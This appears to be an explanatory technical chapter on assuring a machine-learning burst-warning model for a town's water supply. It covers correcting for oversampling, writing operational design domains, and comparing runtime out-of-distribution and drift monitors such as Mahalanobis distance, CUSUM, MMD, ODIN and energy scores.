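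Oversampling is a simpler method, in which the developer repeats rare examples, or adds similar ones, until they make up a larger share of the training data. This gives them more influence on training, but the model then overestimates how common such cases are.

In the earlier example, one minute in 10,000 falls in the run-up to a burst, so a pattern 100 times as common in those minutes as at other times means a true risk of about 1%. If the supplier repeats the run-up readings until they make up half of the training data, the odds of a burst in that data are 1 to 1 before taking the pattern into account. The pattern raises them to 100 to 1, so the model outputs a risk of about 99%.

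Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, gives the standard correction. Let p be the model's output, π the true share of burst readings and π* their share in the training data. Then

corrected p = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·s), with r = π/π* and s = (1 − π)/(1 − π*)

For the town, r = 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 and s = 0.9999/0.5 = 1.9998. With p = 0.99, the corrected risk is again about 1%. The supplier could instead apply r and s as weights during training, so that each burst reading counts as 0.0002 of a reading and each ordinary one as 1.9998. The formula also corrects for label shift without retraining. Setting π to 0.0005 gives the 4.8% risk found earlier for the cold spell.

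When a model is trained on the balanced data, its output of 50% corresponds to a true risk of 0.01%, which is the average. Without the correction, a valve set to close at 50% would close whenever the risk reached that average, and the town would often be without water.

Repeating examples adds no information about bursts, so it may not be worth doing. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of a popular oversampling method, cites a 2022 study by Goorbergh and colleagues in which balancing the data improved the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms only as much as moving the alarm threshold did. The supplier could leave the data unbalanced and set the valve to close when the predicted chance of a burst reaches, say, 2%.

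Some rare conditions don't need oversampling because they follow the same physics as common ones. Only 0.0071% of the power lines in one of GENCO's simulated data sets were overloaded. The model still predicted the load on slightly overloaded lines with an average error of 0.4% of the line's limit, presumably because the same equations govern power flow above and below that limit. A cracked pipe doesn't behave like a sound pipe under slightly more pressure, so the town can't expect its burst model to be as accurate with so few examples.

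The correction formula also assumes that the added examples are typical of real bursts. SMOTE creates new examples by interpolating between existing rare ones, and an example halfway between a night-time burst and a peak-demand burst may resemble neither. Liu tested the formula on SMOTE-trained models across five data sets, none of them from infrastructure. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 9.0 percentage points before the correction and 9.6 after it. Recalibration, which adjusts a model's outputs to match the frequencies in separate real data, reduced the gap to 2.6 points. To recalibrate its model, the town would need real bursts that it hadn't used in training, and it may have only three or four in total.

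## How are the limits of valid operation written down?

The town's supplier cannot collect data on every condition, so it has to write down the burst model's operational design domain (ODD).

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from driving automation. SAE J3016, that industry's standard vocabulary, defines it as the conditions under which a driving system or feature is "specifically designed to function". The definition, quoted in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026), includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and road or traffic characteristics that must be present or absent.

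EASA's guidance uses nearly the same words but applies them to only part of the system, the "AI/ML constituent", which is the model and the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. Conditions for the whole system go into a separate operational domain (OD). The names are confusing because the car industry's ODD corresponds to EASA's OD, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) points out. EASA wants both levels because a description of the whole system lacks the detail that developers need to select data. Applicants must trace the constituent's parameters back to the system's where they can, and experts must review the parameters, their ranges and how they depend on one another.

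The component's ranges can be narrower than the system's, for example if the model performs well enough only in good weather. The rest of the system then has to operate in bad weather without the model.

Few operational design domains (ODDs) for AI in infrastructure appear to be public. Rail has the most developed material. DIN Media's *Specification of Operational Design Domain in Rail* (2025), a free document from a German research project, defines a taxonomy for fully automated rail vehicles, according to DIN's *safe.trAIn* page. A taxonomy lists the kinds of condition an ODD should address, so each manufacturer must still set the limits for its own train.

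No operational design domain (ODD) for a machine-learning model in grid operation seems to be public, and there may be few for water networks or nuclear plants. Grid operators do work within explicit limits. *Assured autonomy* (2025) lists the balance of supply and demand, thermal and voltage limits, and stability after credible failures. These limits describe a safe grid, but a grid can satisfy all of them in a layout absent from the model's training data.

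### From plant conditions to model inputs

A waterworks manager thinks about seasons, pipe layouts and maintenance, but the burst model receives three numbers a minute, so someone has to express those conditions in terms of the numbers.

Werner and colleagues did this for an experimental collision-avoidance system. At system level, both aircraft fly between 10,000 and 66,000 feet. The model that advises pilots to climb or descend receives only the difference between those altitudes, so its ODD needs a range for that difference. Each aircraft can climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet a minute, and the model has a time horizon of up to 60 seconds. Two aircraft heading for each other's altitude can close a gap of 10,000 feet in that time, so the range is 10,000 feet above or below.

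Some conditions are never inputs to the model but still belong in the operational design domain (ODD). Flight rules, for example, affect how other aircraft behave, and therefore which inputs occur and how often. Developers need to record such conditions when they collect data, even if no sensor reports them in flight.

Werner and colleagues set out the operational design domain (ODD) as a table. Each row names a condition and gives its permitted or excluded values, unit, distribution and the sensor that supplies it. They assume that any condition missing from the table is irrelevant, and developers have to check that assumption.

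The table for the climb-and-descend model has 16 rows, but the researchers filled in only seven of the distributions that EASA expects, all for constants. They left out the rest because those depend on the data that developers eventually collect. Some of the constants are also unrealistic. The pilot reacts in zero seconds and GPS has no error, which, taken literally, puts every real flight outside the ODD.

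Werner and colleagues acknowledge that the format also can't express limits that depend on several parameters at once or on time. It therefore permits every combination of individually permitted values, and the town's supplier would have to add a separate rule to exclude full pump speed with very low flow.

### A short ODD for the burst model

With invented but plausible limits, the town's ODD might look like this:

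| Condition at the waterworks | Limit on the model's inputs | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| All seasons, with air temperature from −15 to 38 °C | None, since the model doesn't read temperature | Weather service |
| Pump runs within its rating | Speed from 0 to 100% of the rated maximum, changing by at most 20 percentage points a minute | Every reading |
| Flow and pressure are physically possible | Flow from 0 to 150 litres a second; pressure from 0 to 8 bar; no limit on how fast pressure falls | Every reading |
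| Water can leave the pumping station freely | Flow of at least 30 litres a second when pump speed is above 80% | Every reading |
| Gauges work, with calibration in the past year | At most one missing reading in ten minutes; no pressure value repeated exactly for 15 minutes | Every reading; calibration log |
| Pipes and districts match the current network map | None | Planning department |
| Every valve is in the position the map shows | None | Work-order log |

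The limits must include the readings that bursts produce. If the supplier capped flow at the highest demand on record, or limited how fast pressure may fall, the ODD would exclude readings that should trigger a warning. The supplier therefore caps flow at the most the pump can deliver. The rule that links flow to pump speed sets only a minimum flow, because a burst raises the flow.

Because the first row includes hard frost, the supplier must either find frost data or narrow the ODD. Under the row about the network map, the ODD stops being valid when the new district is connected. The supplier then has to test the model on the new network and issue a new version. Engineers at the train manufacturer Alstom describe such revisions as long and costly in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026).

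No sensor reports the condition in the last row. A crew might half close a valve for a repair and forget to reopen it. The flow rule would probably catch a fully shut valve, but a half-closed one could leave all three readings within their limits while changing what they mean.

The supplier would have to handle this with a procedure. Before touching a valve, the crew opens a work order, which marks the network as outside the ODD and switches off automatic closure. A second person confirms the valve's position before anyone closes the order. Since people also forget work orders, the supplier could run the pump at a fixed speed one night a month and compare flow and pressure with earlier results, though a valve left in the wrong position could still go unnoticed for up to a month.

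### Can recorded data define the limits?

Limits are hard to write by hand when many variables depend on one another. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) propose deriving the operational design domain (ODD) from recorded conditions instead.

Like kernel density estimation, their method places a smooth bump over each recorded condition. The bump has height 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 with distance. If αᵢ(x) is the height of bump i at a new condition x, the overall score is

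α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

where N is the number of records. If only two bumps matter, with heights of 0.6 and 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The condition is inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer chooses what share of valid conditions the ODD may wrongly exclude, say 10%, and applies the method to records kept aside for this purpose. If the developer also has examples of conditions that don't belong in the ODD, the method narrows nearby bumps until those examples score close to zero.

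Christensen and colleagues tested this on the two collision-avoidance models. The ODDs of these models were already known, so the researchers could compare the derived limits with the real ones on a million sample points:

| | Climb-and-descend model | Turning model |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded conditions | 622,110 | 385,925 |
| Accepted points that were inside the known ODD | over 99% | over 99% |
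| Points inside the known ODD that the method accepted | 59% | 46% |

The method rarely accepted invalid points, but it rejected about half of the valid ones. It did much better than the convex hull. In a separate test, the researchers removed one region from the records and declared it out of bounds. The hull still accepted 54.7% of points in that region, while the new method accepted 4.2%. When the new method was given examples from the region, it accepted 0.55%.

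An ODD should show what is missing from the data, but an ODD drawn from the data has the same gaps. The aircraft results show this problem. The method excluded 41% and 54% of the valid sample points, although the researchers had allowed for 10% wrong exclusions. The 10% allowance applied only to new conditions that resemble the recorded ones, and the records did not cover large parts of the real ODD.

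Christensen and colleagues concede most of this. They write that the derived ODD shows where data are dense, "not which operating conditions are safe", and that any unsafe condition in the records stays inside the ODD. They haven't tested how the method performs when conditions change between development and use. They respond that the method errs on the side of caution where data are sparse, and that it should support expert judgement without replacing it.

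The claim that these limits are cautious holds only for the recorded variables. Limits derived from the town's three readings might not exclude a frosty night unless someone realised that air temperature matters and added it. Rejecting valid conditions is also a problem, since the town would lose its burst warnings on unusual nights.

Werner and colleagues, who include Christensen, are stricter. They would use a data set to find conditions that the experts forgot, but not to generate the ODD, because the data may not represent real operation. They are also unsure whether EASA would accept an ODD based on collected data.

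The most sensible use of the method is probably to compare its result with an ODD that experts wrote independently. Conditions that appear only in the experts' version, such as hard frost, are gaps in the data. Conditions that appear only in the derived version are either ones the experts missed or events that should never have been in the training data, such as a week with a valve left shut.

### Adding probabilities

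A list of permitted conditions doesn't show how often each occurs. To address this, Wiesbrock starts from an ontology, a formal description of the things that can occur, their properties and their relations. In the example of automatic train operation, a track consists of segments, each with a length class, a curvature class and a direction, and a signal has a type, a state and a position. Wiesbrock treats every combination of classes as one abstract test case and assigns it a probability.

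The user specifies how often each property occurs by itself and describes the dependencies as functions. An algorithm then calculates how often the combinations occur, since assigning each probability by hand would be infeasible. Suppose 3% of the town's hours are frosty and 5% have peak demand. If the two were independent, they would coincide in 0.15% of hours, or about 13 hours a year. If peak demand is twice as common in frost as it is overall, perhaps because people leave taps running to keep their pipes from freezing, they coincide for about 26 hours a year, and a representative test set needs twice as many such cases.

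Wiesbrock showed that it is possible to build and maintain such a model for a complicated railway environment. There is less evidence that it improves testing. Wiesbrock cites earlier experiments on a simple example, in which even rough probabilities gave much better results than systematically choosing combinations without them. Ideally, the user would keep splitting classes until the tested model's failure rate was uniform within each one, but Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible with realistic resources.

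This approach partly avoids the circularity, because the probabilities can come from sources other than the training data, such as long weather records. But a condition missing from the ontology has no probability, so the result still depends on which conditions the experts thought of.

### Writing a requirement that someone can test

An ODD doesn't specify what should happen when conditions leave it. EASA's objectives call for requirements on monitoring the ODD and detecting out-of-distribution inputs, but these objectives contain no times or error rates, so the applicant has to supply them. "The system shall detect unfamiliar inputs" is untestable, because nobody can list all unfamiliar inputs. A testable version states what the monitor must detect, how quickly, how often it may fail and what state the system must then enter. For the town, two such requirements might be:

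| | Closed valve | Unfamiliar demand pattern |
|---|---|---|
| What the monitor must detect | Pump speed above 80% with flow below 30 litres a second | The unusual patterns in 200 recorded mornings from other towns, chosen in advance |
| Time limit | Before the model's output for that minute reaches the shut-off valve | 30 minutes after the pattern begins |
| Missed cases | None in 300 tests | At most 20 of the 200 |
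| False alarms in normal operation | At most one a month | At most two a month |
| Resulting state | Automatic closure off, shut-off valve unmoved, controller alerted within one minute | The same |

The closed valve breaks a written limit, so the monitor can detect it just by comparing numbers. The unfamiliar pattern may not break any written limit, and the test uses the 200 mornings to stand in for patterns that nobody can foresee. Passing that test is good evidence only if future unfamiliar patterns resemble those mornings.

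The time limit depends on how fast the system acts. The shut-off valve can close after a single warning, so a monitor that needs half an hour of readings leaves the town exposed to a mistaken shut-off for that half hour. The supplier could reduce the risk by requiring several warnings in a row before the valve closes, though the valve would then respond more slowly to real bursts.

Suppliers should state false alarms per month, because rates per reading are misleading. A monitor that wrongly flags one reading in 1,000 sounds accurate, but a month has 43,200 readings, so it would raise about 43 false alarms. (The resulting state in the table is only an example, since leaving the valve open isn't always the safest choice.)

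The permitted rate of misses should follow from how much danger is tolerable. Rail engineers have explicit figures for this. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues list four safety levels, from the lowest, which tolerates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour for each function, to the highest, which tolerates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. They contrast these figures with the 80–99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for, and report that the rail industry doesn't yet use AI for safety-critical functions. But accuracy is a rate per decision and the safety levels are rates per hour, so a comparison requires a conversion:

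dangerous failures per hour = unfamiliar episodes per hour × chance that the model acts dangerously in one × chance that the monitor misses it

Suppose an unfamiliar episode begins once every 1,000 hours, or about every six weeks, and the model would act dangerously in one in ten of them. If the monitor misses 1% of the episodes, the rate of dangerous failures is 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per hour, which just falls within the lowest safety level. This rate counts only failures on unfamiliar inputs, and it assumes that the monitor is no more likely to miss dangerous episodes than harmless ones.

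The 300 tests in the table fit this target because a monitor that missed 1% of cases would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time. For the highest safety level, the monitor could miss no more than one episode in 10,000, and showing that with the same confidence would take about 30,000 tests without a miss.

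## How can an input be checked before the model uses it?

A runtime monitor can check each reading before the burst model processes it. Dario and colleagues would reserve the term "OOD monitor" for monitors that use only the input. If a monitor also uses the model's internal values, an alarm could mean either that the input is unusual or that the model has mishandled an ordinary one. Input monitors can't detect when the model gets a familiar input wrong, but they work with any model, and the simplest are easy to inspect.

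### Range and plausibility rules

The simplest monitor compares readings with written limits, such as the town's minimum flow of 30 litres a second when pump speed is above 80%. An engineer can read this rule, test values on either side of both limits, and prove that the program never accepts a reading that breaks it. This is much harder for a monitor that learned thousands of parameters from data. Dario and colleagues also see it as an advantage of rule-based monitors that they can be verified and certified. *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-Based Aviation Systems* automates part of the work by translating a written ODD into a formal specification. A monitoring tool can then check log files against the specification, and later supervise flights.

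Verification shows only that the program applies the limits correctly. The limits may be badly chosen, or the monitor may receive wrong numbers. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) flew a drone whose model looks for people on a landing site. The model's ODD covered heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres a second and camera angles within 10° of vertical. Satellite positioning doesn't give height above the ground, so the monitor had to subtract the terrain's elevation, which it took from a stored map. An error in the map would have shifted the range of actual heights the monitor accepted, even if it applied the limits correctly.

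The rules separated good conditions from bad ones. On 587 images from all the flights, 74% of the model's detections were correct, and it found 51% of the mannequins that stood in for people. On the images inside the ODD, 96% of its detections were correct, and it found 87% of the mannequins. The improvement would be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately flew outside the limits, for example at 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45°.

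Rules that check readings against limits can't detect a fault that stays within those limits. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, added artificial disturbances to recordings from a sodium test loop with 143 channels of measurements and commands. A simple limit alarm raised no false alarms, but for the median disturbance it flagged none of the affected readings at the three milder of four severity levels and only 11% at the most severe.

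### Summary properties

Limits on single pixels would be useless for a camera image, so Torens and colleagues reduced each image to four numbers:

- brightness, the average grey value;
- saturation, the average strength of colour;
- entropy, a measure of how widely the pixels spread over the 256 grey levels;
- edges, the share of pixels where brightness changes sharply.

They calculated these four properties for every training image and fitted a smooth curve, a beta distribution, to each. They then chose cut-offs beyond which there were too few training images for the model to be trusted. Dario and colleagues adopted the method with a 1% threshold and flagged an image if any property fell outside its range. If each range excludes 1% of normal images, the four checks together can flag up to 4% of them. For a camera that takes one picture a minute, that is up to 58 false alarms a day.

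For the last flight, Torens and colleagues stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to blur the images. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed. The edge value never exceeded 0.01 with the tape and never fell below 0.1 without it. The edge check would therefore have caught every blurred image, while the other three would have been little help. The researchers had chosen the four properties after interviewing experts. The choice of properties would matter in the town too, where a frozen pressure gauge could pass a check on the hour's average pressure but fail one on how much the pressure varies.

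### Checking several readings jointly

Suppose that, at a steady pump speed, the town's flow and pressure have a correlation of −0.9, so pressure nearly always falls when flow rises. In a new reading, both are 2 standard deviations above average. Each value alone is unremarkable, since about one reading in 44 is at least that high, but the two should almost never occur together.

The **Mahalanobis distance** measures how far a reading is from the average, taking into account how much each variable usually varies and how the variables move together. For two variables it is

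D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the deviations from average in standard deviations and ρ is the correlation. For the new reading,

D² = (4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19 = 80

If flow and pressure follow a joint normal distribution, 99.9% of readings have a D² below about 13.8, so the monitor rejects this reading. With flow 2 standard deviations high and pressure 2 low, D² would be only 4.2. The monitor can't identify what caused the rejected reading, which could be a faulty gauge or a second pump being switched on.

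The calculation should also include pump speed, because flow and pressure can both rise when the pump speeds up. The formula extends to any number of variables, with a matrix of variances and correlations in place of ρ.

The limit must also allow readings from bursts, which raise flow and lower pressure. A reading with flow 5 standard deviations above the mean and pressure 5 below has a D² of 26, so the monitor would reject it. The supplier should test the limit on recorded bursts and may have to exempt readings that combine high flow with low pressure.

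*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a framework for comparing detectors, lists two main weaknesses of the Mahalanobis distance: it depends on a good estimate of the variances and correlations, and it assumes that the data roughly form an ellipse. The town's readings may form two clusters, one for night and one for day. The overall average then lies between the clusters, so a reading there has a distance of zero even though such readings are rare. Using separate averages and correlations for night and day would help.

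### Density models

A density model estimates p(x), how common each combination of readings is, and can represent several clusters. The developer adjusts the parameters of a model, such as a neural network, to make the training data as probable as possible. For each new input, the monitor calculates the log-likelihood, log p(x), and rejects the input if the value is below a threshold.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) showed that checking an input's likelihood under a generative model can fail to catch unfamiliar inputs. Several kinds of generative model were trained on small photographs of subjects such as dogs, trucks and horses. They gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers, which they had never seen, than to photographs of the familiar subjects. A threshold that accepted the familiar photographs would have accepted the house numbers too. The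 same thing happened with other pairs of data sets, including clothing and handwritten digits.

Part of the explanation is what training optimises. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) explains that making the training data as probable as possible also minimises, on average, the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model. Inputs that never occur in the true distribution have no weight in that divergence, so training does little to control the likelihood the model assigns them.

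*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that simple images always received the highest likelihoods from generative models, and complex ones tended to receive the lowest. Once the researchers corrected the likelihood score for complexity, it matched or outperformed the best detectors of the time.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes another explanation, which is that the most probable single point can be unlike any ordinary sample. For example, a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values. If each value were drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density would be highest where every value is zero, but nearly all samples would lie about √3,072, or 55, away from that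 point. The paper's test therefore checks whether an input's likelihood is typical of the training data, and it can flag a likelihood that is too high as well as one that is too low. It detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases.

The later work rules out relying on the uncorrected likelihood of images, but it doesn't rule out density models. The effect should be weak for the town's three readings a minute. It could matter if the model read an hour of data, or 180 numbers, because a frozen gauge produces a very simple series that a density model might rate as highly likely. The supplier should include flat series in its tests.

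### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input into fewer numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which developers train the autoencoder on fault-free data and a monitor raises an alarm when the difference between a new reading and its reconstruction exceeds a threshold. Because the autoencoder can keep only limited information about each input, it learns to keep the patterns of normal data and should reconstruct other inputs badly.

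Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method, does the same with straight lines. For flow and pressure, it could keep one number, the position along the line on which pressure falls as flow rises. The reading with both values 2 standard deviations above average is at right angles to this line, measured from the average reading, so PCA rebuilds it as the average reading, with a squared error of 2² + 2² = 8. This is 80 times the average squared error of normal readings, which is 0.1.

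But if flow is 10 standard deviations above its mean and pressure is 10 below, the reading lies exactly on the line, so PCA rebuilds it perfectly even though the training data contain nothing like it. According to *OOD-RL-Bench*, the main limitation of autoencoders in general is that they can rebuild some unfamiliar inputs too well. A range rule or the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is 105 here, would catch the reading.

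In three small artificial examples, *phepy* (2025) detected unfamiliar inputs much better using the Mahalanobis distance of the errors, which accounts for how the errors vary together, than using the usual mean squared error. Letting the network keep more numbers helped in two of the examples but not in the third, whose data varied in only one direction.

### Testing a window of readings

If a pressure gauge starts to read 0.2 bar too high, every reading may still look normal. The error shows up only in a drift test, where the supplier compares many recent readings with a reference set.

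The **Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test** compares one variable at a time. For each value, it calculates the share of readings below that value in each set, then takes the largest difference between the two shares. If pressure normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.4 bar, the gauge error produces a largest difference of about 0.20. With 100 independent readings in each set, the 5% limit is about 0.19, so the test has a reasonable chance of detecting the error. Minute-by-minute readings depend on one another, so the town would need more of them. *Unsupervised Online Detection of Pipe Blockages and Leakages in Water Distribution Networks* uses this test with two levels, a warning for possible drift and an alarm for confirmed drift.

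**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** compares all variables at once. It measures how similar readings are within each set and subtracts how similar they are across the two sets:

MMD² = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is near zero if two sets of data come from the same distribution. In a water network, the length of the time windows being compared largely determines what the test finds. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2024) applied MMD to pressure data by comparing consecutive windows. With one-day windows the test detected weekends, while with one-week windows, which each contain a weekend, it mainly detected the leak. But for rocket-engine data, *Time-Series Anomaly Classification for Launch Vehicle Propulsion Systems* (2026) found that shorter windows gave better estimates of when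 an anomaly started and stopped.

Every leak-detection approach that Vaquet and colleagues reviewed was a form of drift detection.

Drift detectors raise false alarms when their windows contain too few readings. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran daily tests for 30 simulated days on census data with 14 variables and no drift. One detector, the population stability index, adds the KL divergences in both directions and raises an alarm above 0.2. It raised alarms on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150 records, and on fewer than two with 200. Chance alone explains these alarms, because with ten bins and 50 records, random variation produces an average index of about 0.18 (9/50) for each variable.

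Singh's MMD detector rarely raised false alarms, but with default settings it missed nearly all the real shifts, which affected only one variable. The KS test did best, detecting up to 90% of drift days with less than one false alarm in 30 days. That false alarm rate is surprisingly low, because if any one of the 14 variables could trigger an alarm at the 5% level, chance would produce one on about half of the days. Singh reports that a correction for multiple tests reduced false alarms, but the detailed tables show the same counts with and without it.

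A **cumulative sum (CUSUM)** needs no fixed window. It adds up small deviations until the total is too large to ignore:

S_new = max(0, S_old + z − k)

Here z is the latest deviation from normal, measured in standard deviations, and the alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold h. A second sum detects downward shifts. The allowance k prevents ordinary noise from accumulating. The course slides *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) give half the shift one wants to detect as the best choice for k, because no other value detects that shift sooner at the same false-alarm rate.

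### Speed against false alarms

The CUSUM threshold shows the trade between speed and false alarms clearly. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, it takes 10.38 samples on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, according to the software vendor SigmaXL. The table extends this to higher thresholds with a standard approximation, for one reading a minute and independent, normally distributed readings:

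| Threshold h | Average time to detect the shift | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 minutes | 8 hours |
| 8 | 16 minutes | 7 days |
| 10 | 20 minutes | 7 weeks |

Doubling the threshold doubles the delay but makes false alarms about 150 times rarer. For a gauge that drifts over weeks, ten extra minutes don't matter, so the supplier should choose the high threshold. But the valve can close after a single warning, so the town also needs a check on single readings. Starting the sum at h/2 instead of zero is a useful compromise just after maintenance, when errors are more likely. SigmaXL's figures show that this reduces the delay at h = 5 to 6.35 samples, with a false alarm every 430 samples.

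For single readings, the supplier can set the limit on D² according to how many false alarms it is willing to accept. A limit of 13.8 flags one normal reading in 1,000, or 43 a month. To reduce that to two a month, the limit would have to be about 20. The higher limit would still flag the reading with a D² of 80, but would miss some smaller deviations. If flow and pressure are both above average by the same number of standard deviations, the lower limit flags the reading from 0.83 standard deviations and the higher one from 1.0.

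Real readings don't follow a normal distribution exactly, so setting the limit from recorded data is safer. The launch-vehicle paper set its limit at the distance that 99% of its normal data stayed below. The town's target is so much stricter that a full year of normal readings would contain only about 24 above the limit, and all 24 could come from a single unusual evening. The supplier should therefore count separate episodes instead of readings, and use data that was not used to fit the monitor.

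The limit on false alarms has to go together with a required detection rate, as Hodge and colleagues also recommend.

### Results on industrial sensor data

Blakely compared 11 detectors on the sodium loop and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers often use as a benchmark. All the detectors learned only from undisturbed data. Blakely allowed false alarms on 0.1% of readings, which is about three a day at one reading every 30 seconds; at 1% there would be 29. The table gives the share of affected readings that the best detector of each type flagged, at the second of the four severity levels:

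| Disturbance | Real plant, classical | Real plant, neural | Simulator, classical | Simulator, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Growing sensor noise | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Related readings shifted together | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Oscillating flow | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Earlier readings replayed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

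The classical detectors, including PCA and a relative of the Mahalanobis distance, completely caught seven of the nine disturbances on the real plant. The neural detectors, an autoencoder and a forecasting network, never flagged more than 12% of the affected readings. They might still have alerted an operator, since one flagged reading may be enough. The comparison also takes the best result from four classical detectors but from only two neural ones, and Blakely didn't tune any of them to the plant.

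Every detector missed the replayed readings because each reading was genuine and came from normal operation. If a faulty data link resent yesterday's readings to the town's model, checking the time stamps would be more useful than any of these methods.

A detector can also miss one kind of fault while detecting others very well. One of the classical detectors, which measures how fast readings change, rated a frozen sensor as less suspicious than a healthy one because healthy readings always contain some noise. PCA easily detected the frozen sensor. Blakely therefore advises against keeping only detectors that measure the same kind of quantity.

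In *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) tested 30 fault detectors on three data sets from a real distillation pilot plant. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faults detected and has a maximum of 1. The average score was 0.859 on the Tennessee Eastman simulator but 0.532 on the real data, where the best single result was 0.718. The simulator may be too easy. They cite a study in which even an untrained autoencoder scored above 0.93 on it.

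They attribute the difference to three features of real plants: faults develop gradually, sensors are 5 to 20 times noisier, and automatic controllers hide faults by compensating for them. Because of this compensation, the town's monitor has to watch pump speed as well as pressure. The distillation faults develop over 10 to 60 minutes, so a monitor must also either wait for clearer evidence or accept less reliable alarms.

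Both studies found that simulator results don't carry over to real plants, but they disagree about which detectors are best. Hartung and colleagues found that the best neural detectors beat the best classical ones on all three real data sets, with an average F1 score of 0.624 against 0.562. They tuned each method to the data, used real faults and didn't fix a false-alarm rate in advance. Blakely's plant also ran almost entirely in a steady state, and Blakely expects the ranking found there to reverse in plants that often change state. Demand in a water network changes every morning and evening, so the town can't assume that either ranking applies. Its supplier would have to compare both types of detector on the town's own readings, at the false-alarm rate the control room will accept.

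## How can the model itself reveal that an input is unfamiliar?

An input monitor ignores what the burst model does with a reading. Other detectors use values that the model computes on the way to its answer. Suppose the burst model is a neural network. Its layers turn the three readings into, say, 64 internal numbers called features. The last layer combines the features into two scores called logits, one for "burst imminent" and one for "no burst". The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

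pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σ exp(fⱼ)

where fᵢ is the logit of class i.

All of these values depend only on the three readings, so they can't reveal a frost that leaves the readings looking ordinary.

### Scores from the output

The simplest detector flags an input when the model's highest probability is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that networks tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs and on inputs they get wrong. But the probability itself can be misleading. One of their models, trained to read handwritten digits, gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. They attribute this to the exponential function, which turns small differences between logits (the model's raw outputs) into large differences in probability. With two classes, a gap of 3 between the logits gives 95%, and a gap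 of 8 gives 99.97%. Confidence was still useful for ranking inputs, because a randomly chosen digit image received a higher confidence than a random noise image about 90% of the time.

Low confidence can also mean that a familiar input is ambiguous. If a well-documented pressure pattern leads to a burst in half of cases, the burst model should output 50%. A monitor that rejected the reading for low confidence would suppress a warning the town needs.

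Researchers have proposed many alternatives. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) lists about 20 scores, at least six of which use only the model's class probabilities. With two classes, these six all depend on the gap between the two logits and rank every reading in the same order, so the town's supplier would gain nothing by comparing them.

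**ODIN**, from Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, changes the softmax score in two ways. It divides every logit by a constant T, called the temperature, before applying softmax. It also nudges each input value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the model's confidence:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log p_max(x))

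The nudge tends to raise the score of familiar images more than that of unfamiliar ones. The monitor then runs the model on x̃ and compares the new score with a threshold. In one test, with a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, ODIN reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%.

However, Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using 1,000 images from each unfamiliar set they tested. They report that the choice of tuning images hardly mattered, but the town has no examples of conditions that nobody has foreseen. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) describes a way to choose ε without unfamiliar data. For a two-class burst model, dividing both logits by T leaves the order of the readings unchanged, so any improvement would have to come from the nudge.

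The **energy score** uses the size of the logits as well as the gap between them. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

E(x) = −T · log Σ exp(fᵢ / T)

usually with T = 1. Lower energy means a more familiar input. Two readings show the difference:

| | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 12 and 4 | 3 and −5 |
| Highest probability | 0.9997 | 0.9997 |
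| Energy | about −12 | about −3 |

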